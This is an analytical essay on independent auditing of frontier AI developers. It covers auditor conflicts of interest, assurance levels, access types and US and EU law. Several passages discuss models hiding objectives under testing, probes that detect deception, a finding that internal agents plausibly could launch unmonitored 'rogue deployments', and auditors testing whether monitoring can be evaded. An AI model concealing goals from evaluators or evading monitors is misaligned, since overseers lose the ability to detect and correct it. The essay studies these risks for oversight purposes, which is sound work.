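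Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their auditors, but it needs a large enough pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and a specialist in biological weapons can't replace one who studies deception. A public body could instead assign evaluators by subject, at random where several qualify. Developers would then have no choice of evaluator, even when the assignment wasn't random.

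Repeat checks might work better for AI than for pollution in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save a copy of a model and let another evaluator run the same test on it. The second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the colleges did. This would catch invented or careless results, but it would be less useful for a judgement such as "the remaining risk is low", on which two honest evaluators may differ. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, which would make such comparisons possible.

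Three former chairmen of the American securities regulator argued for auditor rotation when Congress reformed corporate auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat had a rotation rule throughout, and its auditors still filed false reports. There was no comparison group without the rule, so nobody can say whether it reduced false reporting. But a new auditor who wants to be hired again has much the same incentive as the old one. Short and colleagues give a better reason to rotate, since familiarity built up between particular people. An evaluator could send different staff each year and keep its institutional knowledge. Those staff would need experience, because inexperienced teams also found fewer violations.

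A ban on fees that depend on a favourable result is sensible and inexpensive, but auditors could still favour a client in the hope of future work. The ban would need careful wording, because a rule against all variable fees would also forbid the accuracy bonus, one of the few parts of the Gujarat package with any separate evidence behind it.

AIUC's exposure to insurance claims works somewhat like a bonus for accurate audits, but it applies only to harms that customers insure against, and AIUC collects more premiums when more agents pass.

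### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that an auditor's main asset is its reputation. If a firm passes everyone, customers will stop trusting its certificates, developers will stop paying for them, and the firm will lose far more than one disappointed client's fees.

An AI developer that voluntarily invites evaluators gains little unless outsiders believe them, so it has reason to choose respected ones. Mowshowitz sharply criticizes OpenAI's terms but calls all four evaluators good picks. METR must also satisfy donors and fellow researchers, who would presumably think less of it if it hid an unwelcome result.

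In Gujarat, though, auditors had reason to build a reputation for leniency. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but plants kept buying them because the law required it. A cheap report met that requirement even if nobody believed it. If AI laws require an audit without checking its quality, developers could also end up buying cheap audits that nobody believes.

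The factory audits are also evidence against the reply that concern for reputation keeps auditors strict. The audit firm was one of the largest in the world and had a valuable reputation to protect, but its auditors still reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. Arthur Andersen had even more to lose. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron collapsed in 2001, and it had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. The scandal destroyed Andersen within a year, but the prospect of such a punishment had not been enough to make its auditors stricter.

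Reputation can only keep evaluators honest if outsiders eventually discover who was right. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its accounts, but an evaluator that underestimates the danger of a catastrophe may look correct for years because the catastrophe hasn't happened. Publishing the results of repeat checks would let customers and donors judge evaluators on something other than whether a catastrophe has happened yet.

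## What an auditor can verify about a frontier AI developer

Even an auditor with no reason to please a developer needs evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is the most detailed proposal for getting it. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. His 47 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which could all expect more work if developers adopted the proposal. Authorship did not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

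They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. By developers, they mean those whose models are at most a year behind the best and who keep their models' *weights* private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

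Comparing a developer's practices with standards is currently the weaker part of an audit because there are no agreed criteria for safety. An auditor can mostly check whether a developer did what it said it would do, and this is easiest to confirm when the developer promised very little.

### Why the proposal covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

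- misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as theft of a model's weights
- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

They compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is reassuring about everyday harm but is little evidence about catastrophes, since a record of past incidents can't include a kind of disaster that has never happened. They deliberately left slower changes off the list, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

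An auditor can correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well protected and still come away with a false picture of the company. Staff may be using a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The developer may loosen a filter soon after the audit or connect the chatbot to a new tool. The chatbot may refuse a harmful request but help with harmless-looking pieces of it in separate conversations. The servers that store the model's weights may be insecure, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the chatbot's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes *abstraction errors*, because the auditor treats one part of the company as if it represented the whole.

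A lead auditor would examine a developer's models, computing hardware and governance together. If the developer's chips did far more work than its known models required, it may have trained a model the auditors haven't heard about. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) planned regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time. It then got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. METR could not have supported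 that conclusion by testing only the companies' public products.

### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level, or AAL, indicates how confident an auditor can be in the findings. It does not grade the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access and duration | What the audit could establish | What it assumes about the company | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
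|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Remote access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, plus a few documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Its statements are largely true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to the inside of key models, plus unredacted safety documents, decision records and interviews across departments | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results and basic security failures | It is not actively deceiving the auditors, and the parts they sampled are typical | Early to mid-2026 |
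| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | It has not tampered with the auditors' monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks built into the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | It has no way of cheating that the system's designers don't know about | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

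A developer might say it tested a new model for hacking ability before release and found the risk acceptable. At AAL-1, auditors would read the developer's account and run their own tests for a few weeks. At AAL-2, they would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, check that the model they have is the one customers use, and interview the staff who approved the release. At AAL-3, they would follow the decision as the company made it and check its use of computing power for models it hadn't mentioned. At AAL-4, they would trust the records of computing power only with evidence from the hardware that nobody had altered them.

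Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. Those developers might, for example, be companies that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

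Both recommended levels depend on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits at these levels may find mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud, and that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under the rules of some other fields. An AAL-1 report is therefore much more useful to a customer worried about a developer's carelessness than to one worried about its lying.

The date for AAL-2 has passed. METR's work inside the four companies went further than a typical AAL-1 audit, and its team at Anthropic has the kind of internal access AAL-2 requires. But AAL-2 also requires accredited evaluators, and the proposal lists an accreditation programme among the things still to be created.

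The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 look optimistic. At those levels, auditors have to be confident that the company has left out nothing important, but a single employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues concede that such completeness is inherently difficult to achieve. They call AAL-4 infeasible today, but think governments may eventually need it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

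### What each kind of access can show

Evaluators describe their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they send requests and see the answers, as a customer does. With white-box access, they can also examine and modify the model's weights and observe its internal calculations as it runs. Grey-box access is anything in between. To audit a company, evaluators also need documents, conversations with staff and a view of how the company uses its own models.

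| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model wrote a working attack program during the test | The model could not do so without its safety filters |
| Model internals | Retraining the model on a small set of examples removes its refusals | Managers knew about this weakness when they approved the release |
| Documents | The release record shows every test that the policy requires | The company has no models that are missing from its records |
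| Staff interviews | Employees in several departments describe pressure to approve releases quickly | The model is incapable of serious cyberattacks |
| Internal deployments | The company's monitoring covers the internal agents that auditors examined | No employee is running an agent elsewhere without monitoring |

An auditor can narrow most of these gaps by combining sources. For example, a release record might show that staff completed a test, while an interview might reveal that they ran it on an earlier version of the model. Internal computing records might then show which version was running.

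Auditors also need access to a version of the model without the public interface's safeguards to estimate the worst it could do. A developer can provide this version remotely without handing over the weights, so Brundage and colleagues include the ability to switch filters off even at AAL-1.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers decide who gets more, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and outside researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. The EU's AI Act mentions access through the public interface and through further technical means, including source code. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft rules for evaluations under the Act, which would specify that these means include weights, hosting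 infrastructure and every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious, because every additional person with access to the weights is someone a spy could bribe or hack. A Google-supported study by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) compared types of access by security risk and proposed shared tiers of access. Auditors could also work at the company's offices or on monitored computers, as lawyers and accountants do when they examine a company for a possible buyer. A more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip where an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

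These precautions make it harder for a developer to refuse access on security grounds alone. Brundage and colleagues say if a developer refuses without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### Can tests show that a danger is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, raise a different objection. They object to relying on tests of a model's behaviour, even careful ones, for claims that something is absent, such as "this model has no hidden objectives". They accept that these tests can establish that a model has an ability, since a model that writes a working attack program can write one. They also accept them for many narrower questions, such as whether a system is biased against a particular group.

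Seth and Sankarapu point out that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model will not deceive people or escape control, while evaluators mostly supply records of what models did in tests. But a model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use. If a model with a hidden objective conceals it throughout the test, it leaves the same record as a model that never had one. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the record which model they are examining, and more tests of the same kind do not help. A safety claim can be true and still be what Seth and Sankarapu call *fragile*, meaning that outsiders can't repeat the check or that the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

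The logic is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but less conclusive for one that sometimes reveals it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and a set of tests exposes 60 of them. The other 40 pass, along with the 900 harmless models. About 4% of the models that passed have a hidden objective, down from 10% of the original group. Passing the tests is therefore some evidence that a model is safe, though it doesn't verify that any particular model is. If all 100 conceal their objectives perfectly, every model passes and the figure stays at 10%.

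Researchers can train a model to have a secret objective and measure how often auditors find it, but a model that developed one by accident might be better or worse at hiding it, and it is hard to know which. Auditors should therefore be wary of putting a number on the risk that remains after an audit.

The legal side of the argument is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and compared the access evaluators would seem to need to produce the evidence each one calls for with the access they routinely had in 2024 and 2025. The evaluators' access did not fully match the requirements in any of the seven cases discussed in detail. However, Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law with its own documents or statements, so many of these texts do not require the proof that governance demands according to the paper's title. The comparison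 also leaves out special arrangements and predates METR's team at Anthropic, though one voluntary arrangement changes little about the access evaluators generally have.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained simple detectors (*linear probes*) on a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 97 of them will also flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten of its warnings will be correct. A probe may also miss a kind of deception absent from its training examples.

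Seth and Sankarapu also cite a contest in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did better than a team without access to its data. This supports deeper access, but it is unclear how much the tools contributed because the teams' access to data also differed. They acknowledge that methods for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to verify such claims alone.

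Auditors can sometimes test whether a developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, by trying to get past it themselves, instead of having to prove that the model lacks a particular objective. METR did this with Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in March 2026. Seth and Sankarapu rightly object that such controls only compensate for a dangerous tendency that nobody has found or removed. But a developer with good controls is still safer than one without them, and auditors can check controls with existing methods.

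The objection matters most for how auditors word their conclusions about models, and hardly affects claims about security or whether managers followed the release policy. In the proposal's sample AAL-1 conclusion, which is suitably modest, the auditors report that they found no evidence in a three-week evaluation that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A certificate that shortened this to "safe against cyber misuse" would make the kind of claim that Seth and Sankarapu criticise.

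### When a finding goes out of date

An audit can go out of date sooner at an AI developer than at a factory. A factory usually has the same machines a year later, while an AI developer may have replaced the model, changed its instructions, adjusted its filters and connected it to new tools. If the factory makes one significant change every three years and the developer makes one every month, a yearly audit will probably still describe the factory when the auditors return, but it will describe the developer's current product for only about one month in twelve.

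Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, partly by chance. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* therefore argues that evaluators can't run a test once and declare a system verified. If a model misbehaves in one attempt out of 100 on average, even 100 tests will miss the problem about 37% of the time.

A *fixed-term* audit, such as the yearly surveillance visit for ISO/IEC 42001, is the easiest kind to plan and pay for. It suits things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for safety or how the company responds to incidents.

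A *per-release* audit examines each important model before customers get it. METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The developer can fix problems before release, but it also has a reason to hurry the auditor, since delay costs it sales. Staff may already have used the model for months, and the developer can change filters and tools after release without issuing a new model.

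*Continuous* auditing uses software to detect changes as they happen and people to investigate its alerts. It can detect a loosened filter within hours. But it needs permanent access to the company's systems, which is expensive and creates another target for hackers, and the software will miss changes it wasn't set up to detect.

Brundage and colleagues recommend timing audits according to how quickly each part of the company changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and monitor the behaviour of public systems automatically. Each certificate would state the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version and filter settings, and the auditors would downgrade or suspend it after a material change.

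Nobody has agreed on which changes are material enough to suspend a certificate. If every small adjustment counted, developers might put off useful security fixes to keep the certificate, but if only a new model counted, a developer could connect the certified model to customers' bank accounts without a review. A scheme could begin with a short list of changes that always trigger a review, including new tools, weaker filters and any increase in what an agent may do without human approval.

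### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates version 1 to 4 December 2025. AEF-1's lead author, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, and several of his co-authors from METR and AVERI also worked on the AVERI proposal, so the two documents are not independent of each other.

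Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment may not depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators choose what to measure, how to bring out an ability and what counts as failure, even though a developer might prefer them to confirm tests it has already selected. Readers should also learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

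The disclosure requirements help readers judge a report, but they don't give an evaluator a right to see more. An evaluator could disclose that it had a week of public access and no permission to publish details, and readers would at least know not to rely much on the result.

Developers describe outside assessments more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says they can confirm a company's findings, add an independent method or supply missing expertise "where appropriate", and the companies usually decide when that is. One developer's safety framework promises to work with outside testers of its safeguards only if the developer thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this framework 25% for outside replication of the developer's tests.

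Governments have also begun to offer guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, completed its first document on best practice for third-party evaluators in 2026. UK AISI, a member of the network, expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state which risk they are testing for and what kind of user they have in mind. This would prevent a common misunderstanding, since a model that gives an ordinary user no help with a weapon may still help a trained chemist who knows what to ask.

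### The shortage of auditors

Auditing a whole company requires expertise in model testing, computer security, biology and corporate governance. Few organisations have all four, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for the combined result.

There is no reliable count of qualified people. METR's own list gives some idea of how little evaluators have been able to do. It contains 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, three of them done without the developer's involvement. Seven are from 2026, and only two of those evaluate a particular new model. A lack of access may have limited the number as much as a lack of staff.

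Recent work inside companies also suggests how many people a full system would need. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI each have six members. Brundage and colleagues compare the safety policies of seven large developers. A team of six at each would require 42 people and cover only a small part of an AAL-2 audit.

Many of the people best qualified to audit frontier developers own shares in them because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar these people from leading audits of companies they hold shares in, but let them contribute as specialists if they disclose their holdings. Accountants often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audits only frontier developers has so few possible clients that it could hardly stay below that limit.

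Auditors may also turn down the riskiest work, because a developer worth thousands of times as much as a small auditing firm could sue it for reporting a serious danger. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, limited so that someone remains liable if the model causes harm. They also suggest training university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. These researchers could help with technical tests fairly soon, but evidence from factory inspections, where training in auditing mattered more than higher degrees, suggests they would also need to learn how to audit.

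## Who approves the auditors and what the law requires

Few organisations can examine a frontier developer, so new ones will have to enter the field. Developers, customers and governments will need a way to tell which auditors are competent. Four kinds of check can apply to an auditor.

Under *accreditation*, assessors read a certifier's files and sit in on some of its audits. A certifier can often work without accreditation, though fewer customers will trust its results. Under *state designation*, a government names particular auditors as qualified for a particular job. Under *professional licensing*, nobody may do the work without the state's permission, which the state can take away, as it can from a doctor or an accountant. *Liability* applies after something has gone wrong. People harmed by a careless audit can sue the auditor, and the prospect of lawsuits should make auditors more careful.

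Courts have been unsure how far auditors' liability should extend. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), accountants had approved the books of an insolvent company, and a lender that relied on the accounts lost its money. New York's highest court held that the accountants did not owe the lender compensation for mere negligence, because one mistake could then expose them to unlimited claims from strangers. They could still be liable for fraud. Many American courts have since made it easier for outsiders to win compensation, but most people harmed by a certified AI system would, like that lender, have no relationship with its auditor.

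Liability also works poorly when the possible harm far exceeds what the auditor can pay. A firm with $5 million in assets and insurance could cover only half a percent of a $1 billion loss. Because the firm would lose no more in a $1 billion disaster than in a $5 million one, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to look for the worst dangers.

### The breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that several hundred thousand women worldwide received. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its approval documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

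The German firm TÜV Rheinland was PIP's *notified body*. In EU law, this is an organisation that a national authority has designated to check certain products against legal requirements. TÜV Rheinland examined the implants' design file and audited PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave the company time to hide the industrial silicone. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

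In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to investigate. The court left national law to determine when a notified body that failed in its duties had to compensate patients.

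National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017. In 2020 it ruled in a health insurer's case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women.

### The factory in Karachi

In August 2012, the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises' clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, to SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. A local partner firm had carried out the inspection. On 11 September, the factory burned down, killing more than 250 people.

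The two failures differ in what the auditors were supposed to examine. TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to test PIP's silicone, but SA8000 required a safe and healthy workplace, so the audit covered exits and fire precautions. The standard stated this requirement in general terms and did not require a fire engineer to inspect the building. RINA defended its work. A factory can lock a door the day after an audit, but barred windows are harder to explain this way.

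In the main cases that followed, no court decided whether RINA had been careless. In January 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed a claim by a survivor and three bereaved relatives against KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer, because the claim came too late under Pakistani law. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, though the exits still affected how many people could escape.

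| Check on the auditor | PIP | Ali Enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Unlikely to have exposed the fraud, since the auditor was competent and the rules allowed announced visits | Could have exposed a weak inspection if the accreditor had watched the local firm at work |
| State designation | Already in place | Absent, but could have required a minimum of fire expertise |
| Licensing | Could have removed a careless auditor, but only once somebody had noticed | Could have made the local inspectors answerable to a regulator in Pakistan |
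| Liability | Led to years of litigation with mixed results | Produced no judgment on the auditor's work in the main cases |

PIP is the more worrying precedent for AI because better credentials for the auditor would probably have made little difference when the rules let PIP prepare for every visit. An AI developer could likewise give auditors a version of a model that customers never use, unless the auditors are allowed to check for themselves which version is running.

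The EU changed its rules after the scandal, and notified bodies must now visit makers of higher-risk medical devices unannounced at least once every five years.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a system for the state to designate *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), AI auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk and in choosing methods for doing so. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

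The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing them. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought that deadline forward to 1 May 2027. The law sets no deadline for designating any IVOs.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It does not have to write its own safety standard, so it could designate two IVOs that test for the same danger in different ways.

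A developer may pay an IVO "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. An IVO could still have a conflict of interest if it hopes to be rehired.

The agency's removal procedures must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. They must also cover lapses in cybersecurity, which the version the Assembly considered in July did not list. This addition is sensible because a model's weights could be stolen from an auditor with access to them.

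Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding that could affect its independence. It does not have to report what it found at any developer, so officials might not learn that an IVO had found a dangerous model.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a patient sues the developer of a medical system that recommended the wrong dose, the developer could present its audit as evidence that it was careful. The patient could reply that the auditor never tested the system on children, and the court would weigh both points. The law has no provision on whether the patient could sue the auditor, so that question falls under ordinary negligence law.

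### What the legislature dropped

SB 813 began in 2025 as a much more ambitious bill. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. It would also have let private bodies that earned fees from developers weaken the legal claims of people those bodies might have failed to protect.

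Legislators then turned to a public commission. On 27 January 2026, the Senate passed a version of the bill that included one, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. By the summer, the bill provided for seven commissioners and two tiers of standards, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains. A *minimum compliance standard* would have shown whether a system met state law's requirements, and an *advanced safety standard* whether it went substantially further.

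Under the advanced standard, an auditor would have assessed whether a system's risk was appropriate, given its purpose, the people it affected, and how likely and severe the possible harms were. This standard came closer than California's final law to having auditors decide whether a system was safe enough.

| | 2025 version | Version of July 2026 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor | Attorney General | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
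| What the auditor checks against | The certifying body's own requirements | State standards, minimum and advanced | Methods the IVO proposes, with existing standards as a guide |
| Effect of an audit in court | Protection for certified developers | Relevant but not conclusive | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the commission unless legislators amended the bill. It argued that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. It also complained that the bill didn't say whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedures, such as public comment.

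These are reasonable objections to having seven people write detailed standards for every industry, but weaker objections to having a commission at all, because it could have relied on specialist working groups, as the committee's staff suggested. The enacted law keeps the working groups but drops the commission and both tiers. A designation will therefore mean that California considers an auditor competent, but the state will not have defined what a safe system is.

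### The register of auditors

SB 813's companion, AB 1405, applies to more auditors and is compulsory. An earlier version of the bill had the state enrol auditors and set some minimum standards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

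To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a list of the laws it audits against, and a description of its services and procedures. It must report important changes to this information within 90 days and keep its audit reports for at least ten years. Those reports could serve as evidence in court if harm appears long after an audit.

The rules on independence are stricter than those in many private schemes. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or accept an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who held a responsible position at the client in the area under audit within the past 12 months. For example, a safety manager who left OpenAI for an audit firm in March could not audit the same safety work that September.

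Registration by itself is weak evidence of competence, because an inexperienced firm can fill in a form and describe a procedure. It does help the state identify whom to investigate after a complaint. The definition of a covered audit also leaves a gap, because an evaluator would apparently not have to register if it voluntarily tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon but doesn't check compliance with any California law.

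California did create one audit mandate the day after Newsom signed these two bills. SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to get independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, would also have required independent audits of developers from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in 2025 to reduce opposition to the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded at the time.

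### Audits first or auditors first?

When the Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, they described the market for AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". They wanted clear standards and professional accountability for auditors. By their reasoning, a mandate that comes too early forces developers to buy audits from unvetted auditors. But auditors also need evidence of demand before they invest, and a mandate is the clearest evidence a government can give them.

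Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material departures from it, and the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, while the public gets a high-level summary, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

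These are the strongest audit terms that any American state has enacted for frontier developers, but they have two weaknesses. First, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for AI safety, and the committee's account mentions no state approval of auditors. Second, each developer writes its own safety framework, so an auditor could accurately report that a company complied with a framework that allows too much risk.

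Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license independent AI auditors. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to carry out the study and make recommendations. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, thinks Virginia could attract new audit firms because it is close to Washington's government technology industry.

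The EU's AI Act requires audits by approved auditors, called notified bodies, but only for a small group of AI systems. An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country. The organisation must be competent, insured against liability and independent of the companies it assesses, and it may not consult for them. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the organisation no longer qualifies.

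Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or decide on welfare benefits, can assess these systems themselves. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. A provider of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces or emotions, may do the same if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment that the device already needs. General-purpose models, including the most advanced ones, don't go through notified bodies.

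The Act limits outside assessment, at least in the early years, on the grounds that certifiers had more experience with product safety than with other kinds of risk. This is a defensible way to avoid careless certificates. It also means that customers will see the same CE mark on systems checked only by their providers as on those examined by a notified body, although the latter will also carry the body's number.

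The AI Act's rules for notified bodies provide for periodic audits and allow the bodies to run additional tests. They don't mention unannounced visits, even though these were one of the EU's main remedies after the PIP breast implant scandal.

### Washington's accord and a draft bill

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its own models and have an internal team check whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of reports.

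The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report, as the National Law Review points out. It names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalties. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a small consultancy with no experience of frontier models and sending the results only to its directors. The accord does suggest that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

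In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which covers both the approval of auditors and the duties of developers. A federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licences if they broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General. A discussion draft is an early stage, even for a bill with sponsors from both parties.

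Anthropic's position on outside testing has also changed. In March 2024 it expected a legal requirement eventually but wanted industry, government and academics to experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing and auditing, comparing frontier models to aircraft. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards. In an accompanying proposal, Anthropic suggested that evaluators be allowed to publish most of their findings and that governments consider a licensing system. A leading developer may be able to afford such rules more easily than smaller rivals, but the rules would also restrict its own releases.

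| Law or document | Who must get an audit | Who approves the auditor | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No disclosure required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly | No state approval mentioned | State officials, with a summary for the public |
| EU AI Act | Providers of some biometric systems and of certain products containing AI | National authorities | Mainly the provider and the authorities |
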